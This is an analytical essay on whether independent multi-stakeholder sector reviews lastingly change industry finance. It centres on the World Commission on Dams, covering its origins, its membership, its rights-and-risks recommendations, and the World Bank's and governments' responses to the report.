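# Do independent multi-stakeholder reviews lastingly change how industries are financed?

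## What a sector review is and how to tell whether it changed investment

A sector review is a time-limited inquiry into a whole industry, rather than a single project, that reports on the industry's record and recommends standards. Since the 1990s, lenders, companies and campaigners have set up reviews of large dams, oil and mining, palm oil, and mine waste. These reviews usually follow a dispute that has become expensive. In *A Watershed in Global Governance?*, their assessment of the World Commission on Dams (1998 to 2000), Dubash, Dupar and colleagues (2001) traced the commission to protests that had made dam lending very costly for the World Bank and its allies in finance and industry.

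Such a review is multi-stakeholder when people from opposed sides, such as industry, governments, affected communities, campaigners and lenders, take part in the work and the decisions. Earlier global commissions mostly followed an "eminent persons" model and drew on distinguished public servants, while the dam commission included both lobbyists for dams and people who had protested against them. Dubash and colleagues argue that this arrangement should produce better-informed decisions and give groups that helped write a recommendation a reason to push for it afterwards. Independence is a separate matter. In a presentation on the dam commission's work, Saneeya Hussain said its independence rested partly on untied money from 53 donors and on a reporting structure free of vested interests.

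A sector review is easy to confuse with a project audit, a scientific assessment or a certification scheme. A project audit covers one dam or one mine. Private banks that follow the Equator Principles (2020), a voluntary environmental and social standard for project loans, call their version an "Independent Review". For high-risk projects, a consultant checks the borrower's impact assessment and advises the bank on whether the project complies. The consultant can fault a resettlement plan but is not asked to judge whether the industry's record justifies more lending. A scientific assessment covers a whole field but mainly establishes what researchers know, whereas a sector review must also get opponents to agree on what investors should do. A certification scheme is permanent and tests particular producers or sites against an existing standard.

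Regulation, unlike all of these, is binding. Dubash (2010), in *Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance*, argued that processes like the dam commission are better at spreading norms than at making rules, and an interviewee in River Resource Hub's *Time for a New Dialogue on Dams* made nearly the same distinction. A sector review can therefore change investment only if someone with money or legal authority adopts its recommendations.

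### Where the money comes from, and when a lender can set terms

A dam or a mine costs a great deal for years before it earns anything. Part of the money is equity, the owners' own stake. The rest is debt, and it can come from several places:

- the host country's state budget, through government loans or a state-owned utility;
- a development bank, such as those of the World Bank Group, which its member governments own and which includes the World Bank (it lends to states) and the International Finance Corporation, or IFC (it lends to companies);
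- an export credit agency, a state body that lends or insures so that its country's firms can sell abroad;
- commercial banks, often in a group that shares the risk.

The mix of finance for large hydropower projects in poorer countries changed a good deal over fifty years, as Plummer Braeckman, Markkanen and Souvannaseng (2020) show in *Mapping the evolving complexity of large hydropower project finance*. Zambia built the Itezhi-Tezhi project in the 1970s with a World Bank loan, a government loan and the state power company's own funds. Nam Theun 2 in Laos, which opened in 2010, drew on the Lao government, four development banks, four export credit agencies, two French agencies and sixteen commercial banks. Uganda's Isimba dam returned to a simpler mix, with 85 per cent debt from China Exim Bank and the rest from the Ugandan government.

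Mines can rely just as heavily on borrowing. Coal companies depend on debt that banks issue or underwrite (Green and Vallee, 2024, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*). A plantation company, by contrast, can expand in stages and borrow against its whole business, which affects whether a lender's standards apply. The Equator Principles cover a corporate loan only if most of it goes to a single project that the client controls, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the total and the bank's own share are at least $50 million. They would not cover a general loan to a plantation group.

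A lender has the most power before it signs the financing agreement. The World Bank's process starts with the "concept decision", when managers decide whether to continue preparing a project and confirm its risk class (World Bank, *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing*). The Bank's older safeguard rules (a lender's binding environmental and social conditions for the projects it finances) then required an analysis of impacts and consultation with affected communities before approval (Bank Information Center, 2026). Under the framework that replaced them, the borrower's promises go into a commitment plan. The Republic of Kenya's *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan* (2025) for a watershed programme states that it is part of the financing agreement. The World Bank's *ESS1 Assessment and Management of Environmental and Social Risks and Impacts* also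 makes borrowers responsible for their contractors.

Private banks that follow the Equator Principles take similar steps. They grade each project A, B or C by risk, require an assessment, and agree on an action plan where the project falls short. For the two riskier grades, they write a covenant into the loan contract, which binds the borrower to comply with the plan. The borrower must then report at least once a year. If it breaks the covenant, the bank first works with it on a remedy and may call a default only after a grace period. Calling a default on a half-built dam puts the bank's own money at risk, so the threat is probably weaker once the bank has paid out the loan. When a later lender refinances the project, signatories commit only to take "reasonable measures" to carry the old obligations into the new contract.

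None of this binds other sources of finance. Many large, wholly privately financed dams in developing countries have to meet only nominal national standards, according to the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED 2015). Replacement finance, which is money from another source that lets a project go ahead after one lender refuses or withdraws, is therefore important. Ghana built its Bui dam with loans from China Exim Bank after the World Bank had declined to support it on social and environmental grounds, according to some accounts cited by Plummer Braeckman and colleagues.

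### Four levels of effect

"Did the review change anything?" is too loose a question to answer. An effect can appear at four levels:

- statements: what institutions say about the review and promise in response;
- rules: the safeguard rules they adopt, along with any exclusion (a stated rule that the lender will not finance a given activity) or moratorium (a temporary stop on new financing, usually until a review is finished);
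- approvals: which projects they then finance, and on what terms;
- total investment: all the money that goes into the industry, whoever supplies it.

A change at one level need not reach the next. Several American banks adopted policies to limit lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (2023) used the different dates at which the banks adopted these policies to look for an effect, and found no meaningful change in average lending or in the mining itself. The rules had changed and approvals, on average, had not. (Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut these loans.)

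Total investment is the hardest of the four to change, but it is not always the right measure of success. If a review asks for better dams rather than fewer, its recommendations could succeed even if spending on dams stays flat or rises. The evidence would then be in the terms of approval: who had to consent, what displaced families received, and which sites the lender turned down. If a review calls for an industry to shrink, a fall in one lender's approvals is weak evidence that the review worked until someone has checked whether other sources of finance replaced the money.

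### The problem of cause

If lending falls after a review, nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to investment without the review. Isolating the review's effect is especially hard because institutions tend to set up a review when the industry is already in trouble. Plummer Braeckman and colleagues recount that hydropower development in general had stagnated in the 1980s and declined in the 1990s under financial constraints and concern over environmental and social harm. Dubash and colleagues add that cheaper alternatives to large dams had become available. The protests that led to the dam commission may also have deterred lenders directly, in which case the fall in lending resulted from the protests rather than the review.

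A review can also affect lending before it reports. Many funding agencies, including the World Bank, put hydropower projects on hold while they waited for the dam commission's conclusions. The review's existence caused that pause, not its recommendations, and the effect may have been only a delay. A rise in lending after the report, on the other hand, does not show that the recommendations failed, because an industry at a low point often recovers and lending might have risen further without them.

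Timing is the easiest evidence to gather on whether a review changed investment. The useful date is when a lender decided to prepare or refuse a project, since a dam that opens three years after a report was almost certainly financed before the report came out. Annual lending totals are a poor substitute because one expensive dam can swing a year's total.

Comparison with lenders that ignored the review goes further. Say that lenders who adopted its standards go from ten projects a year to six, while the others go from ten to eight. The simple before-and-after comparison credits the review with a fall of four. Subtracting the fall among the others leaves two:

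(6 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −2

Economists call this difference-in-differences. *Financed Emissions and Banks* (2026) applies it to 233 banks in 40 countries, comparing the emissions that "Brown" and "Green" banks financed through new loans before and after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024), in *Business as Usual*, show why the subtraction matters. Using records of bank lending from 19 European countries, they found that banks with voluntary climate commitments had cut credit to the sectors they had targeted. But their lending had not changed differently from that of other banks, so the cuts alone do not show that the commitments worked. In a later version, on net-zero commitments, Sastry and colleagues reported no evidence of divestment and ruled out even moderate effects.

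The effect of commitments is also hard to isolate because some kinds of banks are more likely to make them. In the European data, these were the largest banks and those already most exposed to polluting industries. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) draws on a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. In contrast to the European results, it found that banks that had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices than banks that had not. This could be because signing changed the banks or because greener banks were more likely to sign.

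Difference-in-differences also misleads when other lenders finance the projects that adopters refuse, which is the situation that matters most here. In the invented example, both groups might have fallen to seven projects each without the review. If the adopters then refuse one project and the other lenders take it on, the adopters finance six and the others eight. The formula still gives a fall of two, although the industry has lost no projects.

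Loan-level data can partly separate the effect of banks' policies from changes in companies' demand for credit. Green and Vallee studied banks' policies on leaving coal by comparing what different banks lent to the same company in the same year. If the company simply wanted less credit, all its banks should lend it less, so a gap between strict and lax banks suggests the policies caused it. Banks with strong policies did lend significantly less. Green and Vallee also tested whether borrowers replaced the lost credit elsewhere, measuring each company's exposure by the banks it had used before the policies existed. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 20 per cent drop in annual debt issuance. They found little sign of replacement finance, and coal plants with more exposed owners were more likely to close.

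This is the best evidence among these studies that lenders' rules can affect total investment, but the effect seems to depend on how much of the industry's debt those lenders supply. The banks that adopted coal policies had been supplying about 60 per cent of it. Green and Vallee contrast this with earlier work on "Operation Choke Point", a campaign by the US Department of Justice, in which so few banks withdrew that borrowers replaced them completely. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The January 2024 draft estimated the emissions avoided at one gigaton, and the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates 0.62 gigatons. Because the method starts from a bank's policy, it cannot show whether a sector review led the bank to adopt that policy.

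That requires internal records, such as board papers, staff advice and drafts of the rules. Some effects would show up only there, because a project that staff drop early never appears among approvals. Public reporting helps little, since the data that the Equator Principles require banks to publish on project loans cover only deals that reached financial close, when the financing is in place, and leave out those the bank refused. Internal records are hard to access. Even Dubash and colleagues, who had the dam commission's cooperation, could read the minutes of its members' meetings only as background and could not cite them.

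### Why five years and ten

A review has made a durable change if financing decisions differ from what they would have been without it, and that difference survives changes in leadership, prices or politics. We check for the difference five and ten years after the review publishes its report. If a lender's approvals stay low only because nobody wants to build, that does not count as an effect of the review.

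Five years is long enough for a lender to rewrite its rules and apply them to new proposals, but often too short to see the results in large projects. Uganda's Bujagali dam took 13 years of negotiation to reach financial close and another five to build, while Isimba went from concept to operation in under six. After five years, a lender may therefore look unchanged because some of the projects it is approving were designed before the report existed. Five years may also pass without a new president, a price boom or a change of government, in which case a commitment has not been tested much.

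After ten years, the commitment is more likely to have met at least one of them. But a ten-year reading alone cannot distinguish a rule that worked for six years and was then abandoned from one that never worked. It is also harder to interpret, because other events have had ten years to affect lending. A longer interval does not settle the question by itself. *The World Commission on Dams + 10* (Moore, Dore and Gyawali, 2010) returned to the dam commission after a decade, and *Debating dams*, a review of the literature after two decades, found commentators still divided over the commission's influence.

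Taking readings at both five and ten years can distinguish cases that one reading alone could not. If a difference at five years has disappeared by ten, it was reversed, and one can ask who reversed it and under what pressure. If Dubash's argument about norms is right, one would expect a difference to appear only at ten years, since norms take time to shape laws and lenders' rules. However, it is also hardest to prove that the review contributed to a difference that appears this late.

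## 1991 to 2000: how conflict over dam lending led to the World Commission on Dams

Campaigners could put pressure on only some of the funders of large dams. A government could ignore protests at a dam site and keep building, but the World Bank depended on its member governments, and activists could get a public hearing in some of their capitals. *Addressing conflict over dams* (Schulz and Adams, 2022) describes such lenders as the campaigners' most vulnerable targets. In 1988, activists at a conference held by the International Rivers Network, a Californian campaign group, listed demands for donors, including public access to lenders' documents and a full count of each dam's costs. Two years later, Indian activists testified to a subcommittee of the US Congress about the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River in western India. Members of Congress then wrote to the Bank asking it to reconsider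 its support.

The Bank had also given its critics standards to judge it by. It issued its first official statement on the environmental effects of its projects in 1984 and created an environment department in 1987. But the department's staff had little influence, and colleagues often treated environmental and social concerns as obstacles to lending. Campaigners could therefore show that the Bank was breaking its own rules, which was much easier than proving that large dams were a mistake in general.

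### Sardar Sarovar and Arun III

Opponents of dam lending succeeded at Sardar Sarovar. The Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement) began its campaign in 1989 with non-violent protests and hunger strikes, and some of its members stood in the rising water of the reservoir. In 1991 the World Bank's board set up an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme. The review examined a single project, unlike the sector reviews that came later. Schulz and Adams recount that in 1992 Morse's team found that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to withdraw from the project. The Bank withdrew in 1993.

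By then the Bank had probably paid out most of the loan. AlterNet's *Damming the World Bank*, a critical opinion article from 2005, puts the loan at $450 million and the unspent part at $170 million, which would mean the Bank had paid out about $280 million, or 62 per cent. The article gives no source for these figures. The Indian government then paid for the rest of the work. The reservoir began to fill in 1993, and India finished the dam in 2017 after a series of Supreme Court cases.

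The withdrawal changed what the Bank financed but did not stop the dam, and it may even have left the displaced villagers worse off. Some activists told Schulz and Adams that they had privately regretted losing the Bank's potentially moderating influence on the Indian government. A Bank source doubted that the Bank had had much influence, because Indian officials had never listened to it much. That view suits the Bank, but India's readiness to continue without the loan gives it some support.

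The effects on the Bank are clearer. In 1993 it created an Inspection Panel, to which people harmed by a project can complain that the Bank has broken its own policies. Dubash and colleagues trace the panel to the Narmada protests. Japan's government also withdrew support from Sardar Sarovar, the first time it had left a development project for environmental and human rights reasons. Campaigners had seen an independent review achieve in about two years what protest alone had not.

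The campaigners' second victory was over Arun III, an expensive hydropower dam proposed for a remote Himalayan valley in Nepal. The Bank cancelled its planned loan in 1995. Dubash and colleagues attribute the cancellation to protests within Nepal and an intensive global campaign, but the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000) notes that public pressure may not have been the deciding factor. Arun III is therefore weaker evidence of the campaigners' power than Sardar Sarovar, where the Bank followed a published recommendation to withdraw.

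### The Bank reviews fifty of its own dams

In June 1994, on the World Bank's fiftieth anniversary, 326 groups from 44 countries called for a moratorium on its lending for large dams. Their statement, the Manibeli Declaration, was named after one of the first villages that the Sardar Sarovar reservoir would flood. They wanted the moratorium to last until the Bank met several conditions, including a fund to compensate people displaced by earlier dams. They also wanted people with no stake in the result to conduct an independent review of every large dam the Bank had financed (more than 500 by the campaigners' count).

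Six months later the Bank announced a smaller review. Its Operations Evaluation Department, which assesses the Bank's own projects, would study 50 dams from the files and leave field visits to a second phase. The evaluators finished in mid-1996 and found that resettlement had been inadequate in half of the cases, but that the large majority of the dams had brought more benefits than costs. They advised the Bank to keep lending for dams and pay more attention to its environmental and social policies.

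Much of the dispute that followed was about how to count one group of dams. By the policies of earlier years, the evaluators rated only 10 per cent of the sample unacceptable. By the Bank's newer policies they rated 26 per cent unacceptable and 48 per cent "potentially acceptable", which leaves 26 per cent that were acceptable as they stood. In a sample of 50, that is:

13 acceptable + 24 potentially acceptable + 13 unacceptable = 50

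Of the 50 dams, 37 were acceptable if the middle group is included. The International Rivers Network counted only 13. It excluded the 24 dams in the middle group because they would become acceptable only if someone repaired the harm they had done, and it argued that this rarely happens once a project is complete. A study of the Bank's files could hardly settle the disagreement, since the answer depended on what had happened to the displaced families afterwards.

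Campaigners also objected that the reviewers worked for the Bank, whose loans they were judging. The Bank published a summary but kept the full study internal. After copies leaked, critics accused the Bank of exaggerating the benefits in the summary and quoting selectively from the study. In April 1997, 49 groups from 21 countries asked the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, to reject the study's conclusions and hand the work to an independent commission. A month earlier, people affected by dams in 20 countries had met in Curitiba, Brazil, and demanded a review of all large dams that international aid and credit agencies had supported.

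### The workshop at Gland

The Bank needed a partner that its opponents would trust, so it invited the World Conservation Union (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, to co-host a workshop. IUCN accepted on two conditions. The workshop had to address how to choose among water and energy options, rather than how to build better dams, and the participants had to range from the most radical activists to the most conservative companies.

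The participants met for two days in April 1997 in Gland, Switzerland. The facilitator, Anthony Dorcey, let them vent for the first morning. Later he had each of them talk to a randomly chosen participant and introduce that person to the group. By the end, they had agreed that an independent commission should carry out the next study and cover all large dams, not only those the World Bank had financed.

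The two sides supported a commission for different reasons. Campaigners had been asking for an independent one since 1994 and hoped for a verdict as damaging as Morse's, this time on the whole industry. Dam companies wanted to end the delays that protests caused, and some hydropower firms thought a clear standard would make investment less risky and help them compete with other energy sources.

The Bank's motives are harder to establish. Its senior water expert conceded that it "didn't have the moral authority to make these judgements". Patrick McCully of the International Rivers Network thought that the Bank wanted to draw attention away from its own failures, and AlterNet cites the inquiry's wide scope as a sign of this. However, campaigners at Curitiba had also asked for a review that went beyond the Bank's dams, so the scope alone is weak evidence of that motive. AlterNet also suggests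 that the Bank expected that opponents who had helped write reasonable rules would have no grounds to protest against dams that followed them. This fits the Bank's position at the time, when controversy had already reduced the number of dams it financed.

Governments, which commission most large dams, were barely present. The only ministry official at Gland came from China. One influential activist later said that the anti-dam movement would take part only if governments had a weak role, because it opposed their water and energy policies. The weak government role kept campaigners involved, but it also meant that the commission would have less influence over the people who decide whether to build dams.

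Much of what is known about the mood at Gland comes from 91 interviews and written responses that Schulz and Adams collected in 2019 and 2020. The respondents included eight of the twelve commissioners, ten people who had been at Gland, ten of the commission's staff and 25 members of its advisory forum, and some had more than one of these roles. Their recollections are valuable for details that nobody minuted, such as the names in the hat, but are much weaker evidence of motives and causes. By 2019 the respondents knew how lenders and governments had treated the report, which may have affected what they remembered. Three commissioners, including the chair, had died. The quotations are also anonymous, so readers cannot judge what a speaker had to gain from a particular version of events.

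One activist recalled being surprised at how easily the Gland meeting agreed on a commission, and thought the Bank and IUCN had more or less settled it beforehand. This recollection shows what the activist suspected, but it is poor evidence that the two organizations had made a deal. Dubash and colleagues, who followed the commission while it was at work, are probably more reliable on points of fact. They count 39 participants at the meeting, whereas Schulz and Adams give around 30.

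### Choosing the commissioners

The commission's mandate was to review how well large dams had served development and assess the alternatives, which met campaigners' demand for a judgment on past projects. It was also to develop internationally acceptable standards for dams, from planning to decommissioning, which would give lenders and companies the rules they wanted for future projects.

A working group of six people from the Bank and five from IUCN began the selection with the chair, Kader Asmal, who was then South Africa's water minister. Campaigners respected him as a veteran of the anti-apartheid struggle and a professor of human rights. Dam builders noted that he had approved part of a large dam scheme in Lesotho.

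Choosing the other commissioners took much longer. Campaigners called the first list of ten candidates "an insult" because it included no direct representative of affected communities and no active opponent of dams, and they threatened more than once to leave. One person involved remembered discussing about 60 nominations in telephone conferences that lasted for hours. Asmal eventually threatened to resign. The working group then let a few representatives of the opposing interests join the selection, and in January 1998 participants at an emergency meeting in Cape Town agreed on twelve names.

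The main addition was Medha Patkar, a founder of the Narmada movement. She would serve with Göran Lindahl, the head of ABB, an engineering company that made turbines for large dams. The others were three more members from civil society, including Joji Cariño, an indigenous activist from the Philippines; two academics; the head of an Australian river authority; a former president of the dam engineers' international association; an Indian diplomat as vice-chair; and an official from China's water ministry.

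Opinions differed on whether the commission's membership was balanced. AlterNet describes it as split equally among pro-dam, anti-dam and mixed views. Brazil's Movement of Dam-Affected People believed that most of the commissioners favoured dams, while Indian water officials complained that both Indian members opposed dams.

The Chinese member, Shen Guoyi, resigned in January 2000 after taking little part. A commissioner and a staff member who spoke to Schulz and Adams linked her departure to the sensitive Three Gorges dam, then under construction, or to new priorities at her ministry, but neither explanation came from the Chinese government. China did not respond to a request for a replacement, and the commission's secretary-general, Achim Steiner, took her seat. The commission lost a good deal of authority with governments when she resigned, because China was building more dams than any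 other country.

### Thirty months of work

A forum of 68 organisations from 36 countries, including affected people's groups, utilities, aid agencies and export credit agencies, served as a sounding board for the commissioners. It met only twice before the report came out, and membership did not imply endorsement of the findings. Asmal kept the difficult bargaining among the twelve commissioners, using a method from the African National Congress called "sufficient consensus", in which members settle what most can accept, leave the hardest issues for later and give nobody a veto. This helped commissioners who had begun as enemies to finish a report together. But the institutions that would have to act on the report had not taken part in the bargaining, so the agreement did not bind them even informally.

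The commission had 53 donors and a budget of just under $10 million. Governments and multilateral agencies supplied 88 per cent of the money. The World Bank gave $1.1 million and industry about $0.9 million. Some donors departed slightly from the rule against conditions. Britain's aid ministry wanted its contribution to support British input, and the Asian Development Bank reserved its money for consultations in Asia. Dubash and colleagues found no sign that such requests substantially changed the outcome.

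Between May 1998 and November 2000, the commission produced eight detailed case studies, studies of India and China, 17 thematic reviews and a survey of 125 dams. It also received 947 submissions and held four regional consultations, which 1,400 people attended. India refused to host the first consultation, and the commission moved it to Sri Lanka at the last minute. In all, the commissioners looked at about 1,000 of the world's more than 45,000 dams, in varying depth. They warned that their review could not be a final verdict, particularly because few owners had collected data on conditions before construction.

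### What the commissioners concluded

The commissioners found that dams had made an important contribution to development. Dams supplied 19 per cent of the world's electricity, and 30 to 40 per cent of irrigated land relied on them. But the commissioners also found that in too many cases, people and nature had paid "an unacceptable and often unnecessary price". Dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. Dams also tended to open late and over budget. Irrigation dams typically fell short of their targets, while hydropower dams came closer to theirs.

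The commissioners were especially concerned that dams often harmed poor and indigenous people who received none of the water or power. For this reason the World Commission on Dams rejected the "balance-sheet" approach, in which planners add up a dam's benefits and subtract its costs. If a dam brings a city $100 million in benefits and costs the people of a valley $60 million, the balance sheet shows a gain of $40 million, whether or not anyone in the valley receives any money.

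The alternative was an approach based on rights and risks. Under this approach, planners first identify the rights that a project could affect, including rights to land, livelihood and a say in decisions, and then determine whose rights are at risk. People who bear a risk involuntarily, such as families in the path of a reservoir, have a formal place in the negotiations alongside the governments and investors who chose to take it on.

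Five core values supported the approach: equity, efficiency, participatory decision-making, sustainability and accountability. From these the commissioners derived seven strategic priorities:

- gaining public acceptance of key decisions;
- assessing all the options, with social and environmental factors given the same weight as economic ones;
- improving existing dams and settling the claims they have left behind;
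- sustaining rivers and the livelihoods that depend on them;
- recognising people's entitlements and sharing benefits with them;
- ensuring that developers and governments keep their commitments;
- sharing rivers between countries for peace and development.

AlterNet counts 26 guidelines for putting the priorities into practice. They apply at five decision points: assessing needs, choosing among alternatives, preparing a project, building it and operating it.

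All twelve commissioners signed the report. Patkar added a comment arguing that it did not address the wider problems of a development model of which dams were only one symptom. Many of the people Schulz and Adams interviewed regarded the unanimous signature as the commission's main achievement. This unanimity was remarkable given how the selection had gone, but it did not commit any lender to anything.

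### What one requirement would have asked of a lender

The report's provisions on agreements with displaced people went well beyond existing practice. Suppose a development bank is considering a loan for a hydropower dam that would displace 2,000 families, 400 of them indigenous.

Before the dam was designed, the bank would first ask the government for evidence that the country needed the power and that an open assessment had favored the dam over the alternatives. If the government had already chosen the dam without comparing it with alternatives, the bank would send the government back to the assessment stage.

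Next, the developer would negotiate with the families over land, housing and a share in the benefits. They would have to reach a legally enforceable agreement, such as a contract that a family could take to court. For the 400 indigenous families, the process would also follow the principle of free, prior and informed consent, so they could agree to or refuse the project before it started. The bank would verify that these agreements were in place before the developer invited bids for the construction contract. If the indigenous families refused, the developer would have to change the project or drop it. The bank could not approve the loan just because the developer had consulted them.

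The bank would check again before the dam went into operation. If the developer had promised families irrigated land but they were still in temporary housing, the dam could not yet start operating.

The commissioners asked for a concluded agreement with the displaced people, rather than the consultation that the Bank's safeguard rules required. At Sardar Sarovar, this requirement would have applied before the main construction and most of the lending, whereas Morse reported when the dam was already partly built. It would also have made the Bank a slower and more demanding lender than its competitors. The commission could only advise, and it could not impose the same terms on other lenders, so a government that disliked them could seek another lender or, as India had done, pay for the dam itself.

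## From 2000: who adopted the dam report and who refused it

When the World Commission on Dams launched its report in London on 16 November 2000, the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, attended but promised nothing. He said the critical test would be whether the Bank's borrowers and project financiers accepted the recommendations. John Briscoe, the Bank's senior water adviser, had helped to design the commission and had led the team that briefed Wolfensohn, and he later wrote much of the Bank's formal reply. His account, *Overreach and Response* (Briscoe 2010), is therefore detailed but far from neutral.

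Most institutions accepted the commission's five core values and seven strategic priorities. According to Moore and colleagues, whose lead author had been a commissioner, agreement broke down over the 26 guidelines for putting them into practice. Some readers took the guidelines as advice that each country could adapt, while others thought they would stop dam construction altogether.

Several of the guidelines, such as those on dam safety and environmental assessment, described what good developers already did. Briscoe objected mainly to four demands:

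- indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent, which he regarded as a veto;
- several rounds of negotiation before a project could go ahead;
- a settlement of the claims left by earlier dams before lenders funded new ones;
- no development bank money for water projects in countries that were not negotiating in good faith with their neighbours over shared rivers.

It mattered a great deal whether lenders had to comply with the guidelines. The commission's chair, Kader Asmal, said after the launch that they were "not laws to be obeyed rigidly". But Briscoe counted the word "compliance" more than 60 times in the chapter that set them out, and campaigners soon demanded compliance from lenders. If the World Bank had promised to comply, anyone harmed by a breach could have complained to its Inspection Panel. By Briscoe's figures, a project with a dam was already 64 times as likely as other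 projects to draw such a complaint. Adopting the guidelines would probably have given opponents of dams many new grounds for complaint.

Some campaigners agreed with the critics about the guidelines' likely effect. Within a week of the launch, two leaders of the International Rivers Network wrote that the provisions on planning and consent "would virtually preclude future dam projects". They meant this as praise, but it supported the claim that the guidelines were a disguised ban.

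### The replies

The World Bank took about a year to respond, according to AlterNet. It set out its position most fully in its 2003 water strategy, where it called the commission's values and priorities appropriate principles but said it would not "comply with the 26 Guidelines". The Bank argued that requiring consent would undermine the state's right to decide for the whole community, that working with countries not yet negotiating over shared rivers would be more useful than refusing to deal with them, and that negotiation at every stage would make almost any dam impossible. It would keep to its own safeguard rules, which the commission had described as the most sophisticated among international donors. *Free, Prior And Informed Consent And The World Bank Group* recounts that the Bank also turned down a request to extend the consent principle to non-indigenous people when it revised its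 resettlement policy in 2001.

India rejected the report outright. In February 2001 its water ministry wrote that the commission had ignored the government's views and its data on successful projects, and that the recommendations were unacceptable.

China's reply was just as hostile. Briscoe quotes a suggestion to retitle the report "Anti-dams and anti-development", which he attributes to a Chinese government document of 15 January 2001. But Dubash and colleagues cite a document with the same date, which they describe as the Bank's internal talking points from a discussion with the Chinese government. If the two are the same document, Briscoe is quoting the Bank's notes of a meeting. The quoted text also dates China's withdrawal to 1998, although the Chinese commissioner did not formally resign until early 2000. China almost certainly opposed the report, but the exact wording of its reply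 is less certain than Briscoe implies. China later joined the hydropower industry's own forum on standards.

Germany went furthest in adopting the report. Its development ministry (BMZ) and technical aid agency (GTZ) accepted it as a basis for decisions, and the government told its aid agencies to follow the guidelines, as Christopher Schulz wrote in Water Power Magazine twenty years later. Germany also supported a national dialogue on dams in Ghana. Moore and colleagues observe that smaller bilateral agencies took up the commission's framework more readily than the large multilateral lenders. This may be partly because a national aid agency answers to one government, whereas the World Bank's board includes the governments that wanted to build dams.

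Japan's aid agency, JICA, also accepted the report as a basis for decisions, and the bank HSBC and the engineering company Harza supported it. Moore and colleagues record these endorsements but do not name a project that any of the three changed or refused as a result.

South Africa, Nepal and Vietnam took a middle course, joining national discussions among the different interests on whether and how to adapt the recommendations. Even so, South Africa's water minister, Ronnie Kasrils, told Asmal, his predecessor and political ally, that following the guidelines would mean surrendering an elected government's power to campaign groups. Nepal's government wrote of a general consensus that the guidelines could not be implemented.

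Governments were also divided internally. In Brazil, some energy agencies ignored the report, while the National Water Agency took part in the commission's forum and in the work that followed. But in February 2001 the head of the National Water Agency objected to making the guidelines compulsory, warning that dam finance would be paralysed if the World Bank treated them as standard requirements.

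### Overreach, sabotage or the wrong yardstick

Briscoe argues that the commission caused its own rejection. In his account, activists who understood how lenders worked won control of the process, kept governments at a distance and produced rules that those governments were supposed to obey. Borrowing countries, which had often been timid on the World Bank's board, united against the guidelines and gained more control over the Bank's policy.

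Briscoe's opponents reply that he organised much of this opposition himself. In International Rivers' *Dam Crusader's Swan Song*, the campaigner Peter Bosshard wrote, citing "several sources" he did not name, that Briscoe had pressed governments and the African Development Bank to speak out against the report. Briscoe said it was laughable to think he could strong-arm China, India or Brazil. But after the launch the World Bank sent him and a colleague to discuss the report with officials in Ethiopia, China, Nepal, Thailand, Laos, Brazil and Jordan, so he had the opportunity to influence their replies.

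Two pieces of evidence suggest that the opposition did not depend on Briscoe. First, India was not on that list of countries, yet it rejected the report completely. Second, the Asian Development Bank's managers, unlike the World Bank's, intended to comply with the recommendations, and borrowing governments objected when they were told this at a meeting in Manila two months after the launch. China's representative objected strongly, and those of Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Vietnam called the report biased and opposed any new conditions. This account comes from a letter to Asmal by Ramaswamy Iyer, an Indian critic of dams who attended the meeting and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition. Briscoe could have lobbied some of these governments beforehand, but it is hard to believe he created all their objections.

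The governments' letters support Briscoe's case against making the guidelines compulsory more than his case against their content. Brazil objected to the guidelines *if* the Bank made them standard requirements, and Ethiopia set a similar condition. Both governments might have accepted the same text as advice.

Secrecy also contributed to the hostile reception. Briscoe says the commission had agreed to circulate a draft to the stakeholders and broke its word. Dubash and colleagues found the commitment less clear, because the work programme promised summaries of the evidence without saying that the commission would circulate them. Members of the advisory forum could still reasonably have expected to see them. The commissioners feared that sharing even interim findings would stall their negotiations. Campaigners then obtained a leaked copy of the final report, while some industry representatives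 first heard of its contents from journalists asking for comment.

Dubash and colleagues conclude that an interim document would have made the reception less hostile. But they think the commissioners would probably never have finished if they had opened the final report to comment.

According to Moore and colleagues, Robert Goodland, a former senior environmental adviser at the World Bank, thinks a small but vocal group of critics sabotaged the institutional response. Briscoe's own account gives this some support, since he describes leading the Bank's review of the report, touring the borrowing countries and then drafting the strategy in which the Bank refused the guidelines. Schulz also thinks the Bank's position may partly reflect Briscoe's personal influence.

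However, Goodland's *The World Bank versus the World Commission on Dams* (2010) also argues that the Bank had long resisted rules that would make dam projects bear their full social and environmental costs. If so, it would probably have resisted these guidelines under another adviser too. Bosshard likewise says that many staff disliked Briscoe's methods but senior managers supported his mission. Sabotage may explain the tone and timing of the Bank's refusal, but it does not explain the responses from Manila and Kasrils.

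The Bank's managers also had a reason to accept the guidelines. Briscoe recalls that after one board discussion the US representative called to warn him that the Bank's position would make it very difficult for the United States to support the next round of funding for the Bank's loans to the poorest countries. If his recollection is right, the Bank refused despite pressure from its most powerful owner. Only the Bank's internal records could show how much of the refusal was due to Briscoe and how much to the Bank's borrowers.

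Navroz Dubash argues that such processes are better at spreading norms than at making rules. His argument is about how to judge the commission rather than why governments rejected it. He could accept everything Briscoe says about the guidelines and still count the commission a success. In *Global Norms Through Global Deliberation?* (2009), he had already argued that formal deliberation can create and spread norms, though he saw multiple challenges.

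The best evidence for this view is the growing recognition of the principle of free, prior and informed consent. By 2010, United Nations declarations and decisions of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had recognised it, according to a paper by Joji Cariño, a former commissioner, and Marcus Colchester, which Moore and colleagues summarise. But indigenous movements were pressing for the principle independently of the commission, so its progress does not show how much the commission added.

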